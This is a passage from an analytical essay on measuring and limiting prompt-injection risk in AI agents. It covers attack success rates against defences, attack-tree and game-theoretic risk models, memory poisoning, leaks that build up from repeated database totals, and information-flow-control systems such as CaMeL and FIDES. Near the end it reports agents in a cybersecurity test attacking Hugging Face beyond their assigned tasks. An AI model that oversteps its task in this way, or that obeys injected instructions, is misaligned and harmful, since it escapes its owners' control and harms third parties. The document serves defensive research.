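The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The lower figure for MELON is for an attacker who knew nothing about the defence, and the higher one is for an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. Keeping the design secret therefore helped somewhat, but most attacks still succeeded.

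The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful material out of a model. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The participants' result pools the efforts of many people, so a typical person might not beat automated search, but the comparison still shows that surviving an automated search is weak evidence that a defence is safe.

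The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure. The attackers also had advantages that a stranger emailing the accountant would lack. In the filter tests, for example, they could see how confident the filter was that a text was hostile. Nasr and colleagues defend such assumptions by arguing that a test should measure the strength of the defence, not the attacker's limited resources. That is the right standard for deciding whether a step is possible, but the resulting rates don't predict how often ordinary attackers would succeed.

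All twelve defences try to detect hostile text or to make a model resist it, and none removes a capability from the agent. The study is therefore strong evidence against numerical claims about injection, but it doesn't weaken the structural results.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two approaches more directly, in attacks on chat systems that lasted up to 500 rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The strongest held for 247 to 277 rounds, so a 200-round test would have missed its failure. A filter on the system's output let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks, but this doesn't guarantee that it would stop every attack, since a filter can only stop what its rules recognise.

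Enforcement outside the model can also be vulnerable if a model helps run it. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, uses a language model to write its rules. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers attacked that part of their own system and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. These rates are low, but the attack would not be possible at all if injected text could not influence the rules.

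A newer model may resist attacks far better but still be more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than to fixed ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues had attacked. Fixed attacks never succeeded, while adaptive ones succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than fixed attacks did with no filter. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

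### Injection rates for recent models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents without leaving any sign in the agent's reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one with 464 participants, who made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

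Those rates are per attempt, and an attacker can usually try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a different Gray Swan test, which used especially strong attacks. The success rate against the same Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. An analyst could justify entering 0.5%, 4.7% or 63% for the same step in an attack tree, depending on the attacker.

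The single-attempt rate isn't enough to work out the success rates for repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 38% of the time, and at least once in a hundred attempts about 99% of the time. The measured rates are lower, probably because attacks succeeded quickly in some test cases and never in others. The average rate over many cases can therefore be low even if the attacker almost always wins in a few of them.

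Attack success rates also vary with the agent's surroundings. In figures that VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

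Later models did better on the same kinds of test. No attack on Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 24 July 2026) succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

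The competitions run in repeated rounds to keep up with attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. By the autumn of 2026, reused competition attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) examined whether this low rate meant that developers had solved the problem.

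The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, built 100 artificial scenarios. In one, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record some health readings instead. The attacker's goals were mostly harmless by design, so that the test would measure whether a model follows injected instructions and not whether it recognises a harmful act. The attacker was a team of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which the attack succeeded:

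| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 94 | 99 | 99 |

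Each row shows the same model under attack. An owner who tested Gemini 4 Argon with the weaker attacker would have recorded a perfect score, but the stronger attacker, with more attempts, broke it in a third of the scenarios. The attacker also improved with experience. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, it succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios with an empty record of strategies, and in 95% when it could add each success to the record and use it in later scenarios.

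These rates probably overstate the danger to a deployed agent. The attackers received a score after every attempt, and the researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally protect Google's models. A model that records a stray health reading might still refuse to send out tax records. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on AgentDojo with the safeguards on, using GLM-5.3 as the attacker. It succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. Under the harsher conditions, attacks on the same model had succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios.

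Kurakin and colleagues suspect that models that are better at injection are also better at other kinds of hacking, because Gemini 4 Argon was both the best attacker and the best at a separate test of exploiting software flaws. They compared only five attacking models, too few to establish the link. If the link holds, an attack success rate measured today will become too low as attackers get better models, even if the defended agent never changes.

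### The dispute over probabilities for intelligent attackers

Risk analysts argued about this problem long before AI agents existed. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely a chain of events is and how much harm it would do. Engineers developed it for systems such as nuclear plants and spacecraft, where equipment failures are not deliberate responses to the safety report.

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security applied the approach to bioterrorism. It used an event tree, a diagram that follows an attack forward from its beginning, and experts supplied probabilities for the branches, including the terrorists' own choices. The US National Research Council reviewed the work in 2008 and advised the department to correct the deficiencies the review found before basing decisions on the work. One of the council's main objections was that terrorists choose their attacks in response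 to defences. It recommended modelling those choices as the decisions of an opponent with goals, not as random events.

Suppose experts expect 80% of attackers to use route A and 20% to use route B, and each route works half the time. The owner then strengthens A until it works only 5% of the time. If attackers keep choosing routes in the same proportions, the overall success rate falls from 50% to 14% (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5). If they notice the change and all move to B, the rate stays at 50%.

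The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox also published a critique in 2008 of the common formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox argued that attackers look for targets that are both weak and valuable, so the three factors aren't independent and multiplying separate estimates can give the wrong answer. The threat also depends on what the defender does, which may include acting on the risk assessment itself.

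Barry Ezell and four co-authors defended probabilistic methods in 2010. They argued that no single method was likely to be enough to assess terrorism risk, but that an event tree could still organise the problem. Its probabilities could come from intelligence experts or from separate models of how attackers decide. They treated a probability as a statement of current knowledge, which analysts should revise when the defences or the intelligence change.

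Gerald Brown and Cox replied in 2011 that even unbiased, well-calibrated experts could mislead a defender, because attackers may act on information the experts lack. Suppose one of two mail filters has a flaw, but the owner's experts don't know which. Given what they know, they correctly put an attack's chance of success against either filter at 50%. An attacker who can test both filters first will choose the flawed one and succeed every time. Brown and Cox recommended decisions that work reasonably well across the different probabilities an attacker might act on.

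Both sides accepted that an attacker's behaviour can depend on the defence, but disagreed mainly about whether probabilities could represent that usefully. Part of the task is easier with AI agents, because researchers can attack a copy of an agent as often as they like, whereas they can't run trial bioterrorist attacks. An estimate such as "this model failed in 34 of 100 scenarios against this attacker with 320 attempts" is the kind of conditional probability Ezell's side meant. Brown and Cox's objection still applies to untested attackers, and experiments on a copy can't show how many people will attempt an attack.

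Attack trees also avoid the council's first objection. The usual rule at an OR gate is to use the attacker's best option without assigning a probability to the choice, so strengthening route A in the example would leave the calculated success rate at 50%. The weakness is that the analyst must still supply the success rates of the basic steps.

Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, note that values for individual attack steps are often the hardest to get. A bank may know how often criminals copy customers' cards but not how often they use a particular device to do it. Their method lets the analyst enter a known value higher in the tree, add facts such as "this attack is more common than that one", and have a program find values for the remaining steps. If the data conflict, the program finds an approximate solution.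 These values are fitted to past data, which may not describe an attacker who has since changed methods.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues for probabilistic methods and recommends broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact probabilities, with the assumptions written beside each estimate. This avoids false precision, but each band also needs to be tied to a specific attacker. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adapting the attack raised its success rate against MetaSecAlign from 2% to 96%, more than a tenfold increase.

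### Models in which the attacker responds

Attack–defence trees are the simplest way to account for an attacker who adapts. The analyst adds a countermeasure to the tree, then an attack on that countermeasure, and so on for as many rounds as seem useful. The tree can then show, for example, that an attacker who disables the firewall regains the outsider's route to the server. But it contains only the responses that the analyst thought of. In *Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems*, Brihaye, Pinchinat and Terefenko (2022) add that the standard theory is static, because it lists the defender's countermeasures but doesn't model the defender acting during the attack.

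Ahto Buldas, Aleksandr Lenin and others developed a different fix, the fully adaptive model. Earlier calculations of an attacker's profit had restricted the order in which the attacker could try the steps. In 2012 Buldas and Roman Stepanenko showed that such restrictions could make a system look safe when a more flexible attacker would profit. In their model, the attacker can try the steps in any order and choose each one after seeing how the last one went. This attacker's exact profit is hard to calculate, so they calculated an upper limit. If that limit is negative, no attack in the tree is profitable.

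In 2013 Buldas and Lenin modeled an attacker who can retry failed steps and continue after being caught and paying a penalty. If a step costs *c* per attempt and each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost is *c*/*p*. A step that costs $1 per attempt and works 5% of the time therefore takes $20 on average to complete. If there are no penalties, the attacker adds up the expected costs of the steps in the cheapest minimal combination and compares the total with the value of the prize.

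Adaptive attackers are hard to analyze partly because choosing the best strategy is NP-complete, as Buldas and Lenin found. They later tried to make the model more realistic by limiting the attacker's budget, but even a single gate became complicated to analyze. The results also required a more precise estimate of the attacker's prize than experts could probably give, so Buldas and Lenin doubted that the extra realism was worth the effort.

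An injected email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker can afford to repeat even a step that works once in a thousand attempts. Unless the agent's owner limits the number of attempts or makes failure costly, the formula will rate nearly every possible combination as profitable and remove little from the structural list.

"Fully adaptive" also has a narrower meaning here than in the experiments. The attacker in the model chooses freely among the listed steps, but each step keeps the same cost and probability of success. Nasr and colleagues' attackers improved the step itself. Raising a step's success rate from 1% to 95% cuts the average number of attempts from 100 to about one, so an upper limit calculated with the old rate no longer holds.

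Brihaye and colleagues go further and treat the attack as a game. In their example, a thief wants to enter a building that has two street doors, and a guard can watch only one at a time. Under the ordinary reading of an attack tree, the thief can succeed at door 1, because the guard is elsewhere in some sequence of events. Under the game reading, an attack counts only if the thief has a strategy that works whatever the guard does. The thief has no such strategy for either door, because the guard could stay at that door.

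But the thief has a strategy for "door 1 or door 2": wait until the guard stands at one door, then use the other. The OR gate therefore succeeds even though both its children fail. This can't happen with the structure function, so under the game reading, analysts can't use the simple method of working up from the leaves.

They also face harder calculations:

| Question | Ordinary reading | Game reading |
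|---|---|---|
| Does any successful attack exist? | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Is this particular attack successful? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than anything in NP. Checking an attack becomes harder because the attack is now a strategy that has to work against every possible response, rather than a single recorded sequence of events. The analyst must also describe every position in the game and every action open to each side. The theory assumes that both sides can see everything.

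The game reading also counts only attacks that are guaranteed to work, which is not usually what an owner wants to know. An attacker with no winning strategy may still succeed by luck. The ordinary reading is more cautious for listing combinations to avoid, because it includes every attack that could succeed under favourable conditions.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) represents an attack as random movement between states such as "compromised", "detected" and "contained". It uses a Markov model, in which the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Defensive controls change the rates of movement, and the model gives the probability of reaching a catastrophe within a set time. The final score combines this probability with estimates of factors such as how often attacks occur and how severe the harm is.

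The method gives a warehouse robot a risk score of 2,563,283 and a banking agent 966,412. Karim and colleagues state that these scores are "not calibrated to monetary or physical loss units" and are useful only for comparison. Experts assigned the underlying values, and the researchers leave calibration against real deployments to future work. Only the defender can choose a policy in the model, so it doesn't predict how an attacker would respond to a new control.

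### What a new method does to the list

None of these models can include a method that nobody has thought of. If someone discovers one later, its effect depends on where it enters the tree.

Rewording an injection changes only the probability of a step already in the tree, "the model obeys injected text". Nasr, Kurakin and their colleagues mostly measured this kind of effect, so their results don't change a list of minimal combinations.

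A new way to achieve a subgoal adds a leaf to the tree. The tree for stealing a PIN had two minimal combinations: taking the notebook, {*n*}, or intercepting transactions and breaking the weak encryption, {*t*, *p*}. Suppose someone then realises that a thief could watch the victim type the PIN, *s*. This adds a third minimal combination, {*s*}. Locking away the notebook and preventing interception blocked every attack in the old tree, but it doesn't stop a thief from watching, so the blocking set must grow from {*n*, *t*} to {*n*, *s*, *t*}.

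When an attacker finds a new method, a coherent attack tree gains an alternative under an OR gate. This creates new successful attacks and removes none, so a dangerous set of capabilities stays dangerous, but a safe one may become dangerous. The same holds for Spera's hypergraphs, where a new method adds a rule and can only expand what the agent can reach. An owner can therefore rely on a finding of danger as long as the deployment stays the same, but should treat a finding of safety as provisional.

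A discovery can have this effect without any change to the agent. Before researchers showed that loading an image can leak data, an analyst might have called the accountant's assistant safe if it could read strangers' emails, open client files and display images, but could not send mail.

Defenders of attack trees reply that the tree shows where a new leaf belongs. Van hamme and colleagues made this argument for MATRA, and it has some merit. The image route goes under the OR gate for sending data out, beside email and web requests. The analyst doesn't have to reconsider how the attacker reaches the model or the files, and a program can recalculate the minimal combinations immediately. If several deployments share the same tree, one correction updates all of them.

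The structure also shows which defences still work after the discovery. If the owner had removed the assistant's access to the files, the attack still fails, because it needs private data and the new leaf supplies only outbound action. If the owner had instead blocked every known way of sending data out, they must now block one more. Removing everything under one branch of an AND gate therefore protects against undiscovered leaves under the other branches. Most vendors in Willison's collection of attacks had instead blocked ways of sending data out one at a time.

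The reply is weaker when the new method does not fit under any existing gate. For example, the malicious skills that ran programs on OpenClaw without manipulating the model need a new branch near the root, and a defence that protects the model would not block them. The new route may also come from the agent instead of the attacker. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that fault trees can be insufficient for AI systems because they "can actively generate novel failure paths", such as an unforeseen way of completing a task.

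Even an analyst who would put a new leaf in the right place can't add it until someone has discovered the attack method and told them about it. An attacker who finds the method first can use it while the tree still lists the deployment as safe.

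## Is a list of capabilities a good enough description of a deployment?

A list of capabilities can describe a deployment wrongly even if the analyst knows every attack method. It can miss a danger because one label covers several channels, because the harm comes from repeating a permitted action, or because text from an earlier session remains in the agent's memory. It can also raise a false alarm about an agent that has every capability in a dangerous combination but whose design keeps strangers' text from steering it. A list built around untrusted input also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a stranger.

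### Labels that hide a channel

A web search can have effects that outsiders see, such as a change in a website's visitor statistics, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. An analyst who listed web search only as a way to read could conclude that the accountant's client files could not leak, even though the agent could put a client's name in a search.

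Labeling tools more finely helps, but a single tool call can still mix safe and dangerous parts. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads the log of a failed build. The log may influence which file the agent repairs, but it should not determine which tool the agent uses or whether a change counts as approved. The paper's system, CXI, therefore checks each field of a tool call against the sources that influenced it. The agent may copy a line from the log into a comment field but not into an approval field.

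Even a comment can do harm if another program scans comments for commands. CXI treats a field as harmless only if its designers have shown that nothing acts on the contents. In 400 test runs on code repositories, the agent completed 231 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action. Someone must do the work of classifying every field of every tool, and CXI rejects any field left unclassified.

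### Harm from repeating a permitted action

A list of capabilities is the same for an agent that may query a database once and one that may query it a hundred times. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters for data agents, which answer questions by writing database queries.

In their example, a user is allowed to see total tax figures but not any individual's records. The user asks for the total across all regions, then the total for every region except North, where only one taxpayer lives. Each query is allowed, but subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's exact tax.

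Wang and colleagues tested two versions of this attack. In one, the user asks for each figure in turn. In the other, the user states an overall goal and the agent plans the queries itself. Each system faced 25 attempts at each version, and an attempt succeeded if it produced any unauthorised result:

| System | User plans the queries | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents | 8% to 44% | 20% to 40% |
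| Google's BigQuery agent | 12% | 12% |
| Databricks Genie | 0% | 4% |

The commercial figures are based on very few successes (4% is one successful attempt), but they show that the problem extends beyond experimental software.

An owner can't sensibly forbid totals, because producing them is the agent's job. A minimum group size does not work either if the software checks each query alone, since both totals in the example cover many people. Wang and colleagues conclude that a control must track everything the agent has disclosed during the session. An analyst can put the attack in a tree, with a step such as "obtain two totals that differ by one person", but will not discover that step by reading a list of tools.

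### Text that returns in a later session

Meta's Rule of Two applies within one session, so an owner might try to comply by splitting the work across sessions. Suppose the accountant's assistant summarises strangers' enquiries in the morning, with no access to the client files. In the afternoon it starts a new session, opens the client files and sends mail, but reads nothing from strangers. Each session lacks one part of the lethal trifecta. If the assistant has long-term memory, though, it can save an instruction from a morning email and treat it in the afternoon as one of the accountant's own preferences.

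*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests this. The researchers put a hostile instruction into a single tool result, then had the agent carry out ordinary tasks in later sessions. Each session began with an empty context, to which the software added whatever the memory system retrieved for the task. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it worked in a later session, where the instruction could affect the agent only through memory.

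The test covered 155 sequences of tasks and five memory systems, all of which were vulnerable. Some systems kept the instruction word for word, while others rewrote it or kept a fragment. The instruction could also spread, because an agent that acted on it might save a record of what it had done, adding a second copy to memory. Adapting the hostile text to each memory system raised the success rate by roughly 2% to 31%.

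Two other papers report attack success rates for other agents. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), planted documents and web pages got assistants to store false memories about their users, in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5. When an assistant later retrieved such a memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The overall risk is lower, because that range excludes conversations in which the assistant never retrieved the memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of 50.46% across two agents and finds that existing defences against prompt injection do not address the problem.

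An analyst can correct the list by counting memory as untrusted input whenever an earlier session could have stored a stranger's text in it. But that would permanently mark nearly every assistant with a memory as exposed, including those whose memories are harmless. A more precise answer requires the software to record where each stored item came from.

### Agents that strangers' text cannot steer

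Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The task needs all three parts of the trifecta, so the rule flags the agent. But the user's request already determines which tools the agent needs and who should receive the message. If the emails can affect only the wording of the summary, an injection in them cannot redirect it to a stranger, so the warning is a false alarm.

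Information flow control is a way to enforce that condition. The software tracks where data came from and refuses actions that its origin does not permit. The best-known version for agents is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

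1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls.
2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps the results in variables, which the privileged model never reads.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags against the owner's policies before each tool call.

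CaMeL's designers call these tags "capabilities", but they are records attached to data, not things the deployment lets the agent do.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a tool call to the program. This holds however persuasive the injected text is, because the model that chooses the tools never sees it.

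Fixing the tool calls in advance does not stop an attacker from changing their arguments. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in it, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. A hostile message in the channel could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the program would then send its one planned message to the attacker. The tags prevent this if the owner's policy blocks any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. But that policy would also block the legitimate request, since Bob's real address came from the same channel.

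### FIDES and its cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, developed a more flexible system called FIDES. It labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people allowed to read all the sources may read it. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

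FIDES enforces two main policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. Much like CaMeL, FIDES keeps untrusted text away from the planning model by storing it in variables. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner can open a variable when it needs to. After that, the session counts as untrusted and the software blocks consequential actions.

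A middle course is to have the planner ask a quarantined model a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, and receive only a yes or no. A hostile email can make the answer wrong, but a single yes or no cannot contain an instruction. The owner can then decide to let the agent act on such answers.

Costa and colleagues proved that the labels can prevent direct flows of secret data to places outsiders can observe, but the proof does not cover indirect flows. For example, an agent that contacts one supplier if a secret figure is high and another if it is low reveals something about the figure, even if neither message contains it. Blocking indirect flows too would rule out most useful work, because the agent could do almost nothing visible after reading a secret.

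They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o. The first column counts successful attacks, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The others give the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
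| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policies stopped the attacks even on an ordinary agent, but it completed far fewer tasks. Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of that loss everywhere except in travel. Counting every task equally, the unprotected agent completed about 82% of tasks and FIDES with policies completed about 52%. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) likewise put the loss from FIDES and CaMeL on this benchmark at up to 30%. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss from CaMeL comparatively modest.

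Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies forbid. Over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks required the agent to choose its actions after reading the data, compared with 5% of the office tasks. The accountant's assistant would face the same difficulty, because a stranger's question determines what it has to look up.

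The zeros also depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An owner doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use, and could label a dangerous one as trusted. The policies also allow some lesser harms. For example, an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

Attack trees are still useful for agents with information flow control, but the leaves should describe how information can flow rather than what the agent can do. The analyst would replace "the agent reads strangers' email" with "strangers' email can influence who receives a message". The same gates and calculations then apply. The list gets longer because it needs an entry for each pair of a source and an action, so ten sources and ten actions make 100 entries.

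### Successors in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to information flow control. Benchmarks let the unprotected agent act freely, but real agents often ask a person to approve consequential actions. They therefore assumed that an ordinary agent must ask before every consequential action, and counted the tasks each agent could finish without any approvals. With the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1%.

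PRUDENTIA tells the planning model what the policies are, so it can look for a plan that complies. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once and the agent can do all ten. But one careless approval then covers everything in the email. The researchers assumed that people would stop harmful actions, but most of the developers in Anthropic's study let a clearly dangerous command through.

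CaMeLoT checks CaMeL's program before it runs. It converts the program into a diagram of possible steps and checks their order against rules such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network". If the program breaks a rule, the privileged model receives an example of the violation and tries to repair the program. A list of capabilities cannot express such a rule, because an agent has the same capabilities whether it asks for approval before or after acting. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

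Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL: one that read a database, one that sent notifications, and one that coordinated the other two. The coordinator treated the database's contents as untrusted but included them in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed a hostile database entry as a trusted instruction and emailed private data to an outsider.

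This resembles Spera's result about joining safe sets of capabilities, but the cause here was the loss of trust labels when text passed from one agent to the next, not the agents' permissions. Peters-Gill and colleagues' extension, multi-CaMeL, preserves the labels by sending instructions and data separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks completed, but the reduction was smaller with more capable models.

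### Harm without an outsider

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no outsider had told them to. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

A tree that requires untrusted input cannot represent such a case. The missing alternative goes beside untrusted input, under an OR gate. Let *u* mean that untrusted text steers the agent, *m* that the model takes the harmful action without outside influence, *p* that the agent has private data, and *s* that it can send data out. The tree for a leak becomes

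AND(OR(*u*, *m*), *p*, *s*),

with the minimal combinations {*u*, *p*, *s*} and {*m*, *p*, *s*}. No owner can remove *m* by changing permissions. If the analyst treats it as always possible, private data and outbound action are enough for a leak, and removing untrusted input no longer blocks every path. The owner has to give up one of the other two, or restrict how the agent combines them.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that can read a calendar, change events and send email. Its user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a meeting. The assistant moves the meeting, as it should, but its email to the user's colleagues mentions the appointment. Nobody attacked the assistant, and it used each tool for its intended purpose.

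Information flow control stops this leak only under some policies. A rule against sending colleagues data they aren't allowed to read would block the email. But Kolluri et al. let an agent send data if the recipients may read it or if no untrusted text influenced the decision, so their policy would allow the email if the calendar counts as trusted. They state that their method does not cover a model's own misunderstandings, so it can replace human approval as a defence against attackers but not as a check for mistakes.

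Groups of agents can also fail in ways that their permissions don't show. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that all belong to one organisation, with no attacker. It describes six types of failure, one of which is that agents built on similar models make the same mistakes. If a company uses one agent to check another's work and then moves both to the same model, the checker may start to miss errors it used to catch, even though the list of capabilities hasn't changed.

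### Starting from unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method used in aviation and other high-risk industries. It does not need an attacker, and it recognizes that a loss can occur even when every component works properly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets out its steps. The analyst first identifies the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then maps the system's controllers (the people or programs that give commands) and the feedback they receive. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard, and works out why a controller might give them.

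Doshi and colleagues applied an adapted version to the calendar assistant. They listed the people it affects, what each of them values, and how the assistant could damage it. The user values privacy, and the colleagues value prompt notice of changes. This led to two rules that software can check:

- no email may contain data that is private to someone other than the recipient;
- after every change to an event, the assistant must email each person attending.

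An attack tree for leaks would produce the first rule but not the second, because the second is about harm caused by doing nothing. The rules also conflict if the owner relies on removing capabilities to enforce them. Taking away the email tool would prevent every leak by email, but the agent could no longer tell anyone that the meeting had moved.

The researchers then described the assistant and its rules in Alloy, a language for checking software designs. Without the rules, Alloy's checker quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With the rules, it found no violations but still found sequences in which the assistant did its job. The checker covers only sequences up to a fixed length. The researchers had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a running agent.

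Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from documents published by real developers. Their control structure has three controllers: the safety team, a software engineer and the agent, which changes the company's code.

One unsafe control action they found is a stop command that the safety team gives after the agent has already done harm. A slow approval procedure or a delayed warning might cause this. An inventory of the company's controls would still list the stop command, since the command itself works. But whether it protects anything depends on how fast the agent acts compared with the people watching it.

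Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees for this work because, in their view, such trees trace accidents to failures of single parts and assume a clear triggering event. This objection applies less to attack trees, whose steps often use parts that work as designed, as in the theft from the accountant. An analyst could also add "the stop command arrives too late" as a leaf. But STPA prompts the analyst to consider the timing of each command, while an attack tree includes timing only if the analyst thinks to add it.

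They also used a related method that looks at how ordinary work changes over time. With it, they identified a risk when a company upgrades the model behind its agent. The agent's behaviour may change overnight, while the monitoring remains tuned to the old model. The permissions stay the same, so the list of capabilities would not show the new risk. This method assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately evades monitoring.

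STPA depends on the analyst's judgement at least as much as attack trees do. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same documents. They used a language model to suggest scenarios and warn that this may have skewed the selection. They did not rank the hazards or confirm that any of them occurs in a real company. STPA also has no equivalent of expanding a tree, so its list of unsafe control actions does not show which sets of capabilities are just large enough to cause a loss.
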